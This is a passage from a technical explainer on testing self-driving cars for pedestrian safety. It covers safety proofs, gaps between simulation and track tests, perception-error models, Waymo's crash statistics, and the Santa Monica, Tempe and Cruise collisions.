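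Assuming that pedestrians will stay within smaller areas lets the car make progress, but the guarantee then covers only people who keep behaving as the data suggest. For example, observing someone stand still for ten seconds provides no evidence of how fast they can set off.

### When people break the assumptions

Koschi and Althoff measured how often pedestrians exceeded the assumed limits on the same four drives near Munich. Their default acceleration limit was by then 1 m/s². Of the 15,650 pedestrians in the data, 6.9% exceeded this limit and 5.8% exceeded the speed limit of 2 m/s. The team attributes most violations across all road users to measurement errors and incomplete maps, so these percentages don't show how often pedestrians actually broke the limits.

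After each violation, the program raised the limit to the measured value plus a margin. Koschi and Althoff consider the starting values reasonable because the raised ones were on average only slightly higher. That is hard to accept for pedestrians, whose average raised acceleration limit was 2.18 m/s², more than double the original. In the example with the person 1.5 m away, raising the limit from 1 m/s² to 2.18 m/s² means the car can no longer pass at 30 km/h with a guarantee of safety.

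Raising the limit makes the car's next plan safer, but the current plan may already have brought the car too close to the pedestrian. How much room remains depends on the car's speed. In a simulated case from Koschi and colleagues, a pedestrian walked onto a crossing against a red light. A car travelling at 45 km/h could avoid the pedestrian by braking, but at 50 km/h it could do so only by swerving into the next lane, which another vehicle might have occupied.

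### What the proof leaves out

A proof that a trajectory is safe holds only if the rest of the car performs as assumed. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. If the car misses a pedestrian, the program predicts no area to avoid around that person. Braking can also fall short of what the proof assumes. If a wet road cuts the deceleration from 7 to 4 m/s², a car doing 30 km/h stops 3.7 m past the verified stopping point. Pek and Althoff limited planned braking to 4 m/s² in their driving experiments, which leaves a reserve on a dry road but makes the car slow down earlier.

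Software can fail even when the mathematics is right. About a quarter of the unjustified interruptions on the recorded drive occurred because the program that calculates fail-safe trajectories didn't find one, probably because of numerical problems. In a car, this would lead to an unnecessary stop. A fault that wrongly approved a trajectory would be much worse, and the proof wouldn't reveal it.

The fail-safe stop may also surprise the driver behind. When the car stays in its lane, Pek and Althoff leave following vehicles out of the calculation because the law requires them to keep their distance. The guarantee therefore does not rule out a rear-end collision.

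Testers can use simulation to look for many of these faults. They can simulate pedestrians who stay within every assumption, and any collision in these runs means that the software or the simulator has an error. In a second set of runs, they can exceed the assumed limits a little at a time, with faster starts, running children or weaker brakes, to measure how soon collisions begin and how hard the impacts are.

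## Checking the simulator against track tests

A safety proof and a simulated test can contain the same mistake, such as overestimating how hard the car brakes. To find such mistakes, developers use a real car to repeat the simulated encounters, usually on a closed track with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. The difference between the simulated and real results is called the reality gap.

The gap between simulation and reality can mislead testers in two ways. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call it false confidence when a simulator misses failures the real car would have, and a false alarm when a simulated failure doesn't occur in reality. A false alarm wastes engineers' time and may lead them to make the car needlessly cautious. False confidence is usually worse, because the fault stays in the car.

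A single agreement figure does not show this distinction. If a planner fails in 2% of real encounters, a simulator that predicts a pass every time is correct in 98% of them but misses every failure.

### Where the gap enters

Errors in vehicle dynamics are the easiest to quantify. From 50 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops 13.8 m after its brakes take hold, while one braking at 6 m/s² needs 16.1 m. If the simulated car brakes at 7 m/s² and stops just short of a pedestrian, a real car that brakes at only 6 m/s² hits them at 19 km/h.

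Timing matters just as much. A simulator can deliver the object list instantly and wait for the planner to finish, but a real car keeps moving while its computers work. At 50 km/h, it travels 1.4 m farther for each extra tenth of a second they take. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a multi-company study of how practitioners test automated driving, reports one participant's observation that neural networks may behave differently after engineers convert and compress them for the car's smaller computer.

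The same study reports that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to simulate accurately. Newer rendering methods help, but materials and reflections are still hard to reproduce.

A simulator can match the real car's stopping distance at one speed even if its reaction time and braking are both wrong, because the two errors can cancel out. For example, the simulated car might react 0.2 s too early but brake at 6 m/s² when the real car manages 7. At 50 km/h the two stopping distances differ by only half a metre, but at 80 km/h the simulated car stops 1.4 m too far along, and at 20 km/h it stops 0.7 m too short.

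Pedestrian behavior is the one source of simulator error that a track test hardly checks. A dummy moves as programmed and won't hesitate because the car crept forward. Even if the simulator and track results agreed perfectly, real people might still behave differently from the simulated ones.

### What a perfect object list assumes

In a planner-only test, the simulator copies its own record of the scene into the object list, so the list includes every pedestrian from the start, with their exact position and speed.

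Some simulators list people the car couldn't see. *Patronus* (2026) tests a driving system in this way, leaving out objects more than 60 m away but not checking whether anything blocks the view. The planner therefore receives the position of a pedestrian behind a parked truck. The paper acknowledges that its scores are an upper bound on what the system could achieve with real sensors. When pedestrians are hidden from the car, that bound is so loose that passing a test is very little evidence that the system would pass with real sensors.

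Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), the rules for carmakers who submit simulated results, also allows "perfect perception", but defines it more narrowly. The simulated system detects objects only within an idealised field of view, and its sensors must have the same positions, angles and range as the real ones. It should not detect a child behind a van until the child comes into view, but after that it never loses track of them.

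Giving a planner a perfect list of objects still helps show how much of a problem comes from the planner itself. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true positions of the objects within the cameras' view. One succeeded in 89.7% of the simulated drives and the other in 56.8%, so a better detector alone could not make the second reliable.

*Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) shows scenes in which wrong predictions led a planner into a collision. The same planner avoided all of those collisions when given perfect perception and prediction. In another of the paper's examples, the real perception software mistook a group of pedestrians for a parked vehicle, which would give a planner no reason to expect them to step off the kerb.

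### Adding missed, late and misplaced pedestrians

Testers can make the list less perfect without simulating any camera images or laser returns. A perception-error model takes the true scene and returns a distorted version of it. *CoPEM* (2022) describes how such a model treats each object:

1. It finds the conditions that affect detection, such as where the object is relative to the sensors.
2. It draws at random whether the system detects the object under those conditions.
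3. If so, it draws errors in position and other properties and adds them to the true values.

The second step is easy to get wrong because missed detections tend to come in runs. Suppose a detector running at ten frames a second misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person for a whole second, in which a car at 36 km/h travels 10 m, would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If the overall rate is still 20% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9⁹, or about 8%.

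*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) models missed detections with a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the system missed the object in the previous frame. Because the errors are random, the study runs each test at least 30 times.

Position errors cause particular trouble with people who are standing still. If someone stands 0.5 m from the car's path and the sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, their position in the list falls inside the path in about 5% of frames, or once every two seconds. Their speed is even harder to estimate. Position errors of 0.1 m in two frames a tenth of a second apart produce a typical speed error of 1.4 m/s, so a motionless person can appear to be walking. Averaging over more frames fixes this but also makes a person who steps out look stationary for longer.

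Even with a good planner, a car can hit a pedestrian if it detects them too late. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated run in which Apollo detected a pedestrian only intermittently until about half a second before hitting them. At 30 km/h, a car covers 4.2 m in half a second but needs 9.1 m to stop.

An error model needs its own check against real data. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports that a low-compute substitute missed objects much as the real lidar detector did. But *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) reports a model that transferred badly. The model was fitted to 46,469 object outcomes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and predicted that a full detector would find 34 percentage points more of the objects than a low-compute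 one. On the recordings used in the study, the difference was 12 points.

Testers can also search for harmful detector errors instead of sampling typical ones. *EMPERROR* (2024) looks for plausible errors that push a planner towards an unsafe trajectory. As with adversarial pedestrians, this kind of search can reveal a weakness but not how often it would matter.

### A hesitating pedestrian, simulated and real

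In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested one pedestrian scenario in a simulator and then on a track. They used Apollo 3.5, released in January 2019, so their results don't describe current software. But they published the outcome of every track run, which lets outsiders check how far to trust the simulator.

In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, hesitates partway and continues. The tests vary when the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 s after the car), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and how long they wait (1 to 3 s). The team built a virtual copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and ran all of Apollo in it, including perception from simulated sensors.

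A run counted as unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of the car's centre, which is 2.1 m behind its front bumper. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% were unsafe, but this share depends on the chosen parameter ranges.

The team then chose seven cases for the track: two that failed in simulation (F), three that passed but were close to failures (M), and two that passed and were among other passes (S). A motorised platform pulled a jointed dummy across the road in front of a Lincoln MKZ. The platform couldn't start automatically, so when the car moved off, someone started a countdown and then triggered the dummy by hand.

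| Case | Minimum distance in simulation | Minimum distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 m (collision), 2.24 m, 4.02 m, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44 m, 3.24 m, 1.58 m, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 m, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 m, 8.01 m, 14.38 m, 8.05 m, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 m, 6.36 m, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
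| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 m, 8.50 m, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 m, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs that the simulator predicted would be unsafe were unsafe, including one collision, and 14 of the 15 it predicted would be safe were safe. With so few runs, the exact 95% confidence intervals for the share of unsafe runs are wide, at about 24% to 91% in the first group and 0.2% to 32% in the second.

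Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat repeated runs of the same case as independent. If all 23 runs were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. But the runs came from only seven cases. Three of those cases had at least one unsafe run, including both that were predicted to fail. Two cases picked at random would both be among those three one time in seven.

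In six of the seven cases, the car came closest to the dummy in the first run listed. If the runs are listed in the order they took place, this would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time. Something may have changed after the first run, such as the timing of the manual trigger. But the pattern may also mean nothing, since anyone who looks for patterns in a small table will find some.

The most worrying result is the first run of M3. In simulation the pedestrian never came closer than 5.85 m, the second-largest minimum distance among the seven cases. On the track the distance fell to 1.94 m, which the team calls a very near miss. The large simulated margin did not indicate this risk, although the case's closeness to other failures did. Testers looking for cases that seem safe in simulation but are dangerous on the track should therefore try those with failures nearby as well as those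 with small margins.

False confidence could also be the larger problem in absolute numbers. If the track percentages applied to all 1,294 simulated cases, about 16 of the roughly 26 predicted failures and about 85 of the predicted passes would be unsafe in reality. The estimate of 85 is probably much too high, because ten of the 15 track runs of predicted passes came from cases chosen for being near failures. The other five runs, of clearly safe cases, all passed, but five passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

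### Replaying the track runs in the simulator

Some of the differences could have come from the manual trigger. To check, Fremont and colleagues measured when and how the dummy moved in four track runs, then simulated each run five times with those values. They compared the car's trajectories using two measures. The Skorokhod distance is the worst deviation between two trajectories, combining metres and seconds so that a delay of 1 s counts as much as an error of 1 m. Normalised dynamic time warping gives the average deviation over the whole trajectory.

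| Track run | Worst deviation, track and simulation | Worst deviation between simulations | Average deviation, track and simulation | Average deviation between simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 (there was no such case, so probably a misprint) | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 (collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

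The simulated and track tests still differed after the team matched the dummy's movement. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. Apollo also wouldn't start from the real car's position, so the team had to move the simulated car a little. The simulations also differed from one another even though the simulator was deterministic, which suggests that the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

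Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was good enough to produce similar behaviour but not to give guarantees about the real car. That seems fair. They used it to find a collision that they could reproduce on a track, where eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, trying all 1,294 cases once would have taken 52 half-days of testing.

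The team also replayed Apollo's logs to find likely causes for the six unsafe runs. In four, Apollo's planner alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth, which ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car kept inching forward while the dummy stood in the road. A planner-only test with a perfect object list might have found the four planning faults, but it would have missed the detection failure.

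### What later comparisons cover

Lambertenghi and colleagues' October 2026 review suggests that comparisons like this one are still scarce. They examined 235 peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap published since 2018. Only 12 were about making pedestrians or other vulnerable road users realistic, compared with 50 about surrounding traffic and 56 about cameras.

The review also found that 76% of the studies try to reduce the gap, but an improved simulator may still be too inaccurate for its purpose. For example, more realistic images may not change how the car drives, and a small timing error can still turn a passed test into a collision if the car has barely enough room to brake.

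To find out which errors matter, researchers have to trace them from the sensors to the car's behaviour and then to the test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the studies' measurements into four families: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies reported measurements from more than one family, and three covered all four. Just 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Even a study that reports measurements from several families may not show that one error caused another.

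The review gives no overall figure for how often simulated and real verdicts agree. It calls for benchmarks that run the same encounters in both settings and publish all four combinations of pass and fail. Fremont and colleagues' results can be arranged this way, but they cover only one scenario and one old version of Apollo. The closed-road test with a hidden pedestrian, described earlier, is newer, but it repeated a scenario selected for being dangerous, so it couldn't show whether a planner that passes in simulation would fail on the track.

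Other tests combine real and simulated parts. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared pure simulation, two mixed set-ups and fully real driving, using a small-scale vehicle indoors. In a mixed set-up, a real car can brake for a virtual pedestrian, as Batkovic and colleagues' Volvo did. This checks the brakes and the timing without endangering anyone. But if testers add the virtual pedestrian directly to the car's list of detected objects, the test doesn't show whether the car would have detected a real one.

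### Assessing a simulator's credibility step by step

Manufacturers who submit simulated results to a regulator must show that their simulator is credible. For example, a developer might want to simulate pedestrians crossing dry streets in front of a vehicle travelling at up to 50 km/h.

The developer should first decide what the simulator will be used for. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that finding failures, comparing two versions of a system, giving a pass or fail, and estimating risk require different evidence. Fremont and colleagues' simulator was useful for choosing track tests, but using it to approve a planner would have been a mistake.

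The simulator's intended use determines its validity range, the conditions in which the developer claims it is accurate. Here the range would include car speeds up to 50 km/h, dry roads and a stated range of walking speeds. Physical tests should reach the edges of this range. For an adult crossing from the near side, Euro NCAP uses a grid of six car speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and five points of impact across the car's front. Carmakers must compare simulated and physical test results in the marked corner cells and, provisionally, in three to five others. Good agreement throughout that grid would support a simulated test at 35 km/h, but not one on snow or one in which the pedestrian stops halfway.

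During calibration, the developer adjusts the simulator to match measurements from the real car, such as braking force, delays and how often it fails to detect pedestrians. Adjusting each part separately makes it harder for an error in one part to cancel an error in another. *Simulation Verification & Validation*, Zhang's report for the UK organisation Zenzic, suggests feeding identical sensor data to the real and virtual versions of a driving system and comparing their outputs.

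The same report proposes checking a virtual street by scanning the virtual and real streets with lidar and comparing the distances between randomly chosen points. This gives a quick measure of overall similarity, but leaving out a parked van would barely change the result, even though the van could hide a child.

The next step is to compare the simulator with physical tests that were not used to calibrate it. Euro NCAP sensibly requires the carmaker to submit its predictions before it picks cells at random for physical testing. At least 75% of these tests must match the simulation. For crossings, the provisional limits allow a difference of up to 0.25 s in the time to collision when emergency braking starts and up to 1 m/s in impact speed. The simulated deceleration curve must also resemble the real one.

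These limits are too loose for a planner that must avoid all contact. A simulation with no collision can count as a match for a track test that ended in a 3 km/h impact. The limits are also the same for optimistic and pessimistic errors, although only optimistic errors create false confidence. In Euro NCAP's "extended range", the rules compare only the deceleration curves, after aligning them at the start of braking. A simulated car that brakes much too early could therefore still count as a match.

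Each physical test also needs to be repeated. In Fremont and colleagues' case M2, the minimum distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 m across runs, so a single run could have made the simulator look very accurate or very inaccurate.

The developer can then use these differences to set an error bound. If the simulator overestimates the minimum distance by up to 0.5 m, a planner that must stay 2.5 m away should keep at least 3 m away in simulation. Fremont and colleagues' largest overestimate was 3.9 m, in the M3 near miss. Adding that to their 2.5 m limit gives 6.4 m, which none of their seven simulated cases would have met. A bound based on the worst error so far may be too small, since the next track run could produce a larger one. More simulations won't reduce the simulator's error, because they all share the same modelling flaws.

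*Sim2Val* (2025) shows how paired tests can also improve an estimate of average performance, by adapting a standard statistical method called control variates. Suppose the average minimum distance is 4.0 m in 20 track runs, 4.6 m in simulations of the same 20 encounters, and 5.2 m in thousands of other simulations. The simulated average for the 20 encounters is 0.6 m shorter than for the others, so these encounters were apparently harder than usual. If real distances change one for one with simulated ones, the corrected estimate for the track is 4.0 + 0.6 = 4.6 m.

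How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between simulated and real results. With plenty of simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − r² times its original value. At a correlation of 0.8, 20 track runs give an estimate as precise as about 56 would without simulation. In Fremont and colleagues' data the correlation is only about 0.5, so their 23 runs would be equivalent to about 31. The method also needs track cases that represent normal use, and Fremont and colleagues deliberately chose theirs to include failures.

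Finally, the developer has to record which versions of the simulator, driving software and car the comparison covered. A new brake model requires new braking tests, and a new camera requires a new perception-error model. A new planner can also invalidate earlier evidence, even if the simulator hasn't changed. If it passes closer to pedestrians than the old one did, it may depend on parts of the simulation that nobody has compared with reality.

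Good records also let outsiders check the developer's claims. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) examines five approaches to assessing credibility and finds that they rely largely on what suppliers report about their own models. It also notes that all five were designed for single models, while a driving simulator combines many. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) calls for evidence that a sensor model is credible within the simulator that uses it, and expects similar documents for the simulator's other parts. A developer would still need to test the parts together, because accurate camera and brake models can produce the wrong stopping distance if the delay between them is wrong.

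## Learning from collisions and mileage on public roads

Driving on public roads shows how a planner copes with real pedestrians rather than a dummy on a track. It also shows how often each kind of encounter happens, which designers of simulated tests have to assume. But this evidence comes only after the car has exposed people to risk, and the worst outcomes are so rare that measuring how often they happen takes a very long time.

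### Pedestrian injuries per mile

Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, which publishes the distance its cars drive without a human driver. Other operators publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. In 2025, Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026.

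Over that distance, Waymo counts seven pedestrian crashes that caused an injury. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93, so its cars had about 93% fewer. That is one such crash every 39 million miles instead of one every 2.9 million. The size of the reduction is uncertain because seven is a small count. If crashes happen independently and at random, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 2.8 to 14.4 crashes over the same distance, which corresponds to a reduction of 84% to 97%.

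This interval allows for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the expected number, 93. Waymo calculates that number from police-recorded injury crashes in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, then scales the result up because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The last step makes Waymo look better, but without it the expected number would be about 63, and Waymo's cars would still have 89% fewer crashes, with an interval of 77% to 96%.

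The benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A crash rate below the benchmark benefits pedestrians, but it doesn't show that the cars are as safe as a careful driver. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of an attentive driver like its NIEON model, but nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

The count also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If the car stopped suddenly and another driver swerved into a pedestrian, the injury wouldn't be among the seven.

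### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. They took a different approach to the problem that operators of automated cars report scrapes that human drivers would ignore. They read the operators' crash reports and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 Waymo crashes over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, from which they calculated a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers.

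Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Pedestrian crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough to report to the police |
| Waymo's crashes | 7 | 1 |
| Expected from human drivers | 93 | 4.2 |
| Difference | 93% fewer | 76% fewer |
| 95% interval | 84% to 97% fewer | 97% fewer to 69% more |

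The independent result is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less overall. By itself, though, it provides almost no evidence about pedestrian safety, because it is compatible with a large improvement or none.

The two benchmarks also differ more than one might expect from their methods. Waymo's works out to 0.34 pedestrian crashes per million miles for human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues' to 0.08, about a quarter as many. Much of the difference probably comes from San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes of all kinds is 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including surrounding places such as Oakland, while Waymo adjusted for driving on the busiest streets. In Phoenix the figures are 1.95 and 1.33, and the correction for unreported crashes is enough to explain that gap.

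As a rough check, applying the lower benchmark to all 271.3 million miles gives about 23 pedestrian crashes for human drivers. Waymo's seven would be 69% fewer, with an interval of 37% to 88%. This probably underestimates the reduction, since Waymo's cars spend a lot of time in dense streets and some of its seven crashes may have been too minor for Teoh and colleagues to count. So the evidence for fewer pedestrian injuries is strong, but the 93% figure depends heavily on the benchmark.

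### What crash reports leave out

Both analyses rely on mileage from Waymo and on crash reports, including written descriptions, that operators file with NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of each crash from the operators' descriptions and compared the results with the coded fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas indicated that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model's output matched in only seven of them. Jang concludes that the wording of the descriptions influenced the model even though its instructions were to consider only where the vehicles touched.

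Such wording can make it unclear whether the car hit the pedestrian or the pedestrian walked into the car. Simple counts of pedestrian injuries are less affected, because the report has a separate field for injuries.

Empty cars also distort comparisons of how often crashes cause injuries. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in crashes had nobody inside, and that this explained about 42% of the apparent difference. Whether a car is empty matters much less for pedestrian injuries, because pedestrians are outside the car either way.

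### How far a fleet must drive to compare deaths

About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, and Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year. The national rate was therefore

7,500 / 3.2 trillion = 2.3 deaths per billion miles

By the rule of three, a fleet needs to drive

3 / 2.3 per billion ≈ 1.3 billion miles

without killing a pedestrian before its developer can claim, with 95% confidence, a rate no worse than the human one. A single death raises the requirement to about 2 billion miles. Showing that the fleet is twice as safe would take 2.6 billion miles with no deaths.

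Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, about a fifth of the basic requirement. A fleet as dangerous to pedestrians as the average American driver would have a 53% chance of covering that distance without killing a pedestrian, so even a record of no pedestrian deaths would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

The national rate is only a rough guide, because it includes motorways and empty country roads. If human drivers kill pedestrians at twice that rate per mile where a robotaxi fleet operates, the required mileage falls to about 640 million miles.

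Injuries are much easier to compare than deaths. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, fewer than 9 million miles without such a crash would be enough. This is why the injury figures are already convincing while the question of deaths is open. Injury figures can't substitute for death figures, though, because a planner might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still fail in the rare high-speed encounters that kill people.

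If a car passes just one pedestrian per mile, Waymo's record amounts to one injury in 39 million encounters. A developer would need about 116 million clean, independent and realistic simulated encounters to support the same rate. The 7,200 clean runs discussed earlier could support only a rate of one injury in 2,400 encounters.

### What a software update does to the count

The mileage calculation assumes that the same system drives every mile, but developers keep changing the planner. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that could make its cars drive on too early after stopping for a school bus. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered releases from 20 August 2025 until the one on 5 November, 11 weeks later.

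Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace they would cover 43 million miles in 11 weeks, about 3% of the 1.3 billion needed. Driving the full distance on unchanged software would take more than six years, and even a fleet five times as large would need 15 months, so a developer who restarted the count with every release would never finish.

Waymo instead combines all its driverless miles. It points out that safety researchers commonly do this, for example when they study emergency braking systems from several manufacturers together. This is a sensible way to measure whether the fleet has reduced injuries so far, but it can't show that the newest release is safe. If an update tripled the risk to pedestrians, the expected number of injury crashes over 43 million miles would rise from 1.1 to 3.3. If the company investigated only when it saw four or more,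 a number that would seldom occur by chance under the old rate, it would catch the change 42% of the time. Meanwhile, the fleet would still look much safer than human drivers.

An intermediate approach gives partial weight to miles driven on earlier software. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer must price. The model starts from a common crash rate, then adjusts it for the city, the software version and the combination of the two. When a version has few miles, its estimate is based mostly on data from other versions, and its own record counts for more as the miles build up.

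The combination matters because an update could improve safety on wide roads in Phoenix and reduce it in San Francisco. Jang tried the model on 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas. The model gave a city's own record only 12% to 46% of the weight, even though the data included crashes of every kind, which are far more common than pedestrian injuries. A pedestrian injury estimate for a new release would depend almost entirely on how similar the developer assumes the release is to earlier ones. Simulation can help check that assumption by running the old and new versions through the same encounters.

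### The Santa Monica collision

Individual collisions can reveal weaknesses long before statistics do. One example is the Santa Monica collision of 23 January 2026, which set off the dispute over human benchmarks described earlier. The fullest official description is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents.

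At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo car dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of an elementary school. It then turned left and drove north, empty, at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

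NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation five days after the collision, describes double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. But the NTSB, working from video, describes vehicles queued at a stop sign. The difference matters for recreating the scene, because a queue forms outside a school every morning and people get out of the cars in it.

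The girl came from between two vehicles on the far side of the road and had almost crossed in front of the car when it hit her. Both circumstances are among the gaps that Petersson and colleagues found in existing test protocols.

Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and then braked hard. The same statement gives the two impact speeds mentioned earlier, under 6 mph for the car and about 14 mph for the modelled attentive driver. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the difference matters to the person hit.

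### Fast reactions and a slower approach

The two impact speeds correspond to a small difference in when braking started. Braking at 7 m/s², a car takes 3.6 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.3 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph, so the modelled driver started braking 2.3 m later, which is 0.3 s at 17 mph. Moving the hand-marked start of the surprise by that much could remove most of the car's advantage or double it. Waymo's claim is plausible, but an outsider would need the video and the timings to check it.

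The same calculation shows what a slower approach would have done:

| Driver | Speed when braking starts | Room to brake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | 3.6 m | Contact at 6 mph |
| Modelled attentive driver | 17 mph | 1.3 m | Contact at 14 mph |
| Waymo's car, slower | 15 mph | 3.6 m | Stops 0.4 m short |
| Waymo's car, slower still | 12 mph | 3.6 m | Stops 1.6 m short |
| Modelled driver, slower | 12 mph | 2.0 m | Contact at 2 mph |

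In the last row, a driver who approached at 12 mph, 5 mph slower than the Waymo car, would have hit the girl more gently than the car did, despite reacting 0.3 s later.

The car could have stopped within the braking distance it used from at most √(17² − 6²), or just under 16 mph. This doesn't depend on the assumed deceleration, as long as the car brakes equally hard in both cases. The real limit may have been slightly higher, since a slower car also covers less ground before its brakes take hold. The comparison is still simplified, because a car that had driven more slowly all along would have been somewhere else when the girl stepped out.

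The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. The car was well under the limit where it hit her, but above the limit of the zone it had just left. It could have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph with gentle acceleration, so these facts alone don't show that it was speeding there.

Koopman objected that Waymo's comparison takes the car's 17 mph approach as given. NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to a school at drop-off time, which can't be determined from Waymo's figures. The agency also expects to examine how the system is designed to behave in and around school zones. The NTSB account, released on 3 March 2026, does not state a probable cause.

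Developers can turn this collision into a test of both the approach and the reaction. The run should start at the school stop, before the turn, so that the planner must choose its own speed past the queue. The tester can then vary the gap the child comes through, her speed and her distance from the car. In half of the runs, nobody should get out, as in the paired tests for needless braking.

### What Tempe and San Francisco added

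Two earlier collisions exposed gaps that more mileage alone would not have explained. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report found that the system had detected her 5.6 s before the impact. The car was then travelling at about 43 mph, was more than 100 m away from her, and needed about 36 m to stop.

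The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't work out where she was going. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

These faults call for different tests. A planner-only test with a perfect object list would have missed the first, because the simulator would have given the woman one steady label and a clear path. Only a test that included the tracking software, or an error model that changes labels from moment to moment, could have exposed it. The second fault reflects a missing test scenario. Simulating one person walking across an ordinary stretch of road could have revealed it, as long as the simulator used the system's own prediction software. The software was only part of the cause, because a safety driver was supposed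 to be watching the road and wasn't.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging probably injured her further.

Pulling over after a crash is usually right, so a developer can easily approve the manoeuvre without asking when it would do serious harm. Simulated tests that end at the first contact, as Pu and colleagues' encounters did, can't reveal this failure. Developers also need runs that continue after the contact, with a person lying in front of the car, beside it or under it, and with sensors that may no longer detect them. In most of those runs, the car should stay still and call for help.

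NHTSA is investigating what the Waymo car did before and after the impact in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the car stopped almost immediately and a remote assistant called emergency services.

The Cruise case also shows how much public crash data depends on what operators disclose. NHTSA later settled with Cruise over its failure to report the collision fully. Teoh and colleagues counted two pedestrian crashes among Cruise's driverless cars, but they could not compare its crash rate with Waymo's because Cruise had not published the mileage they needed.

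### Whether a repair holds on the road

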